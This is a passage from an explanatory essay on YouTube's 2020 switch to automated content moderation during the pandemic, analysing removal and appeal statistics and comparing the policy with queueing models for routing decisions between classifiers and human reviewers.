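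The overall error rate is unknown, because nobody appealed against 97 per cent of the removals. Reinstated videos make up only 1.4 per cent of all removals, but the share of mistakes may be higher, since many owners of wrongly removed videos may not have appealed, especially if their channel received no strike. However, owners probably appeal more often when they have a good case, so the 50 per cent success rate of appeals is likely to be higher than the share of mistakes among all removals.

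The removals also prevented some harm, though the figures show only part of it. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020) reports that 44 per cent of the removed videos had no views, and over 70 per cent had fewer than ten. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, cited this as evidence of the power of AI. But a video with no views may be one that hardly anybody would have watched anyway. The same article, which draws on the *Financial Times*, says YouTube planned to return more of the work to human reviewers.

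The comparison cannot isolate the effect of losing reviewers, for several reasons:

- YouTube changed its standards at the same time. It accepted lower accuracy in some areas, so part of the increase in mistakes came from that choice.
- People at home may have uploaded more videos. International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* reports that YouTube gave this as one cause of the increase in removals but would not disclose how many more videos people had uploaded.
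- The baseline matters. Removals almost doubled from the previous quarter but were only 27 per cent higher than in the same quarter of 2019. The pandemic had also begun before the first quarter of 2020 ended.
- Google changed how it counted appeals in June 2020, so figures from before and after the change may not be fully comparable.

Screen Rant reports that automated systems were the first to flag 10.85 million of the 11.4 million videos that YouTube removed. A person may have reviewed some of these before YouTube removed them, so the figure doesn't show how many decisions the computer made alone.

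Facebook also sent many of its moderators home, but according to International Business Times, having fewer moderators led to less enforcement there. The effect of a reviewer shortage therefore depends on what happens to doubtful posts that nobody has time to check. Enforcement falls if they stay up until somebody reviews them, and rises if the computer removes them first.

Lykouris and Weng's model separates these two questions. With fewer reviewers, the queue moves more slowly and fewer posts get a review, but whether the computer keeps or removes an unchecked post still depends only on the average cost of its type. YouTube's policy was similar in that it removed more where it considered the harm of a missed video greatest. But its managers decided on the change in advance and kept it in place for months, with no rule that returned decisions to people whenever the queue became short. Although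 a shortage of human reviewers prompted the change, it was therefore closer to a commander choosing a new mode on Aegis than to a queue threshold.

### Chatbots and classifiers that get worse

Two papers from 2026 apply queueing theory to newer systems in which a computer acts first and people handle what it can't. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies a service in which a chatbot receives every task and a human agent takes over when necessary. A customer the chatbot can't help has already spent time on it and may then have to wait for a person. Automating more tasks keeps the human agent's queue short only if the chatbot completes enough of them.

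*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) considers a classifier whose reliability changes over time, for instance because fraudsters have found new methods. When its reliability declines, the best policy lowers the threshold for sending cases to people, even though this makes their queue longer. The queue then serves as a temporary store for risky cases. In Lykouris and Weng's rule, by contrast, a longer queue means that fewer cases go to people. If a computer's accuracy declined and it responded only to queue length, it could therefore send fewer cases to people just when more needed a human check, because those cases would make the queue grow.

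Above a certain workload, no policy can keep the system safe without letting the queue grow forever. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive each day and people can check 100. If 8 per cent of the cases need a check, people can handle them all with time to spare. If the classifier gets worse and 12 per cent need one, the backlog grows by 20 cases a day. A better threshold can determine which cases wait, but only more reviewers, fewer cases or a better classifier can stop the backlog from growing.

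Both papers are theoretical, and the YouTube episode was not a field trial of a queue threshold either. A platform could run one by randomly assigning each day a fixed or queue-based threshold, with the same number of reviewers throughout. People would also need to check a random sample of the decisions the computer made alone. YouTube's appeals could not replace this check because video owners chose which decisions to challenge, and nobody appeals when a harmful video stays online.
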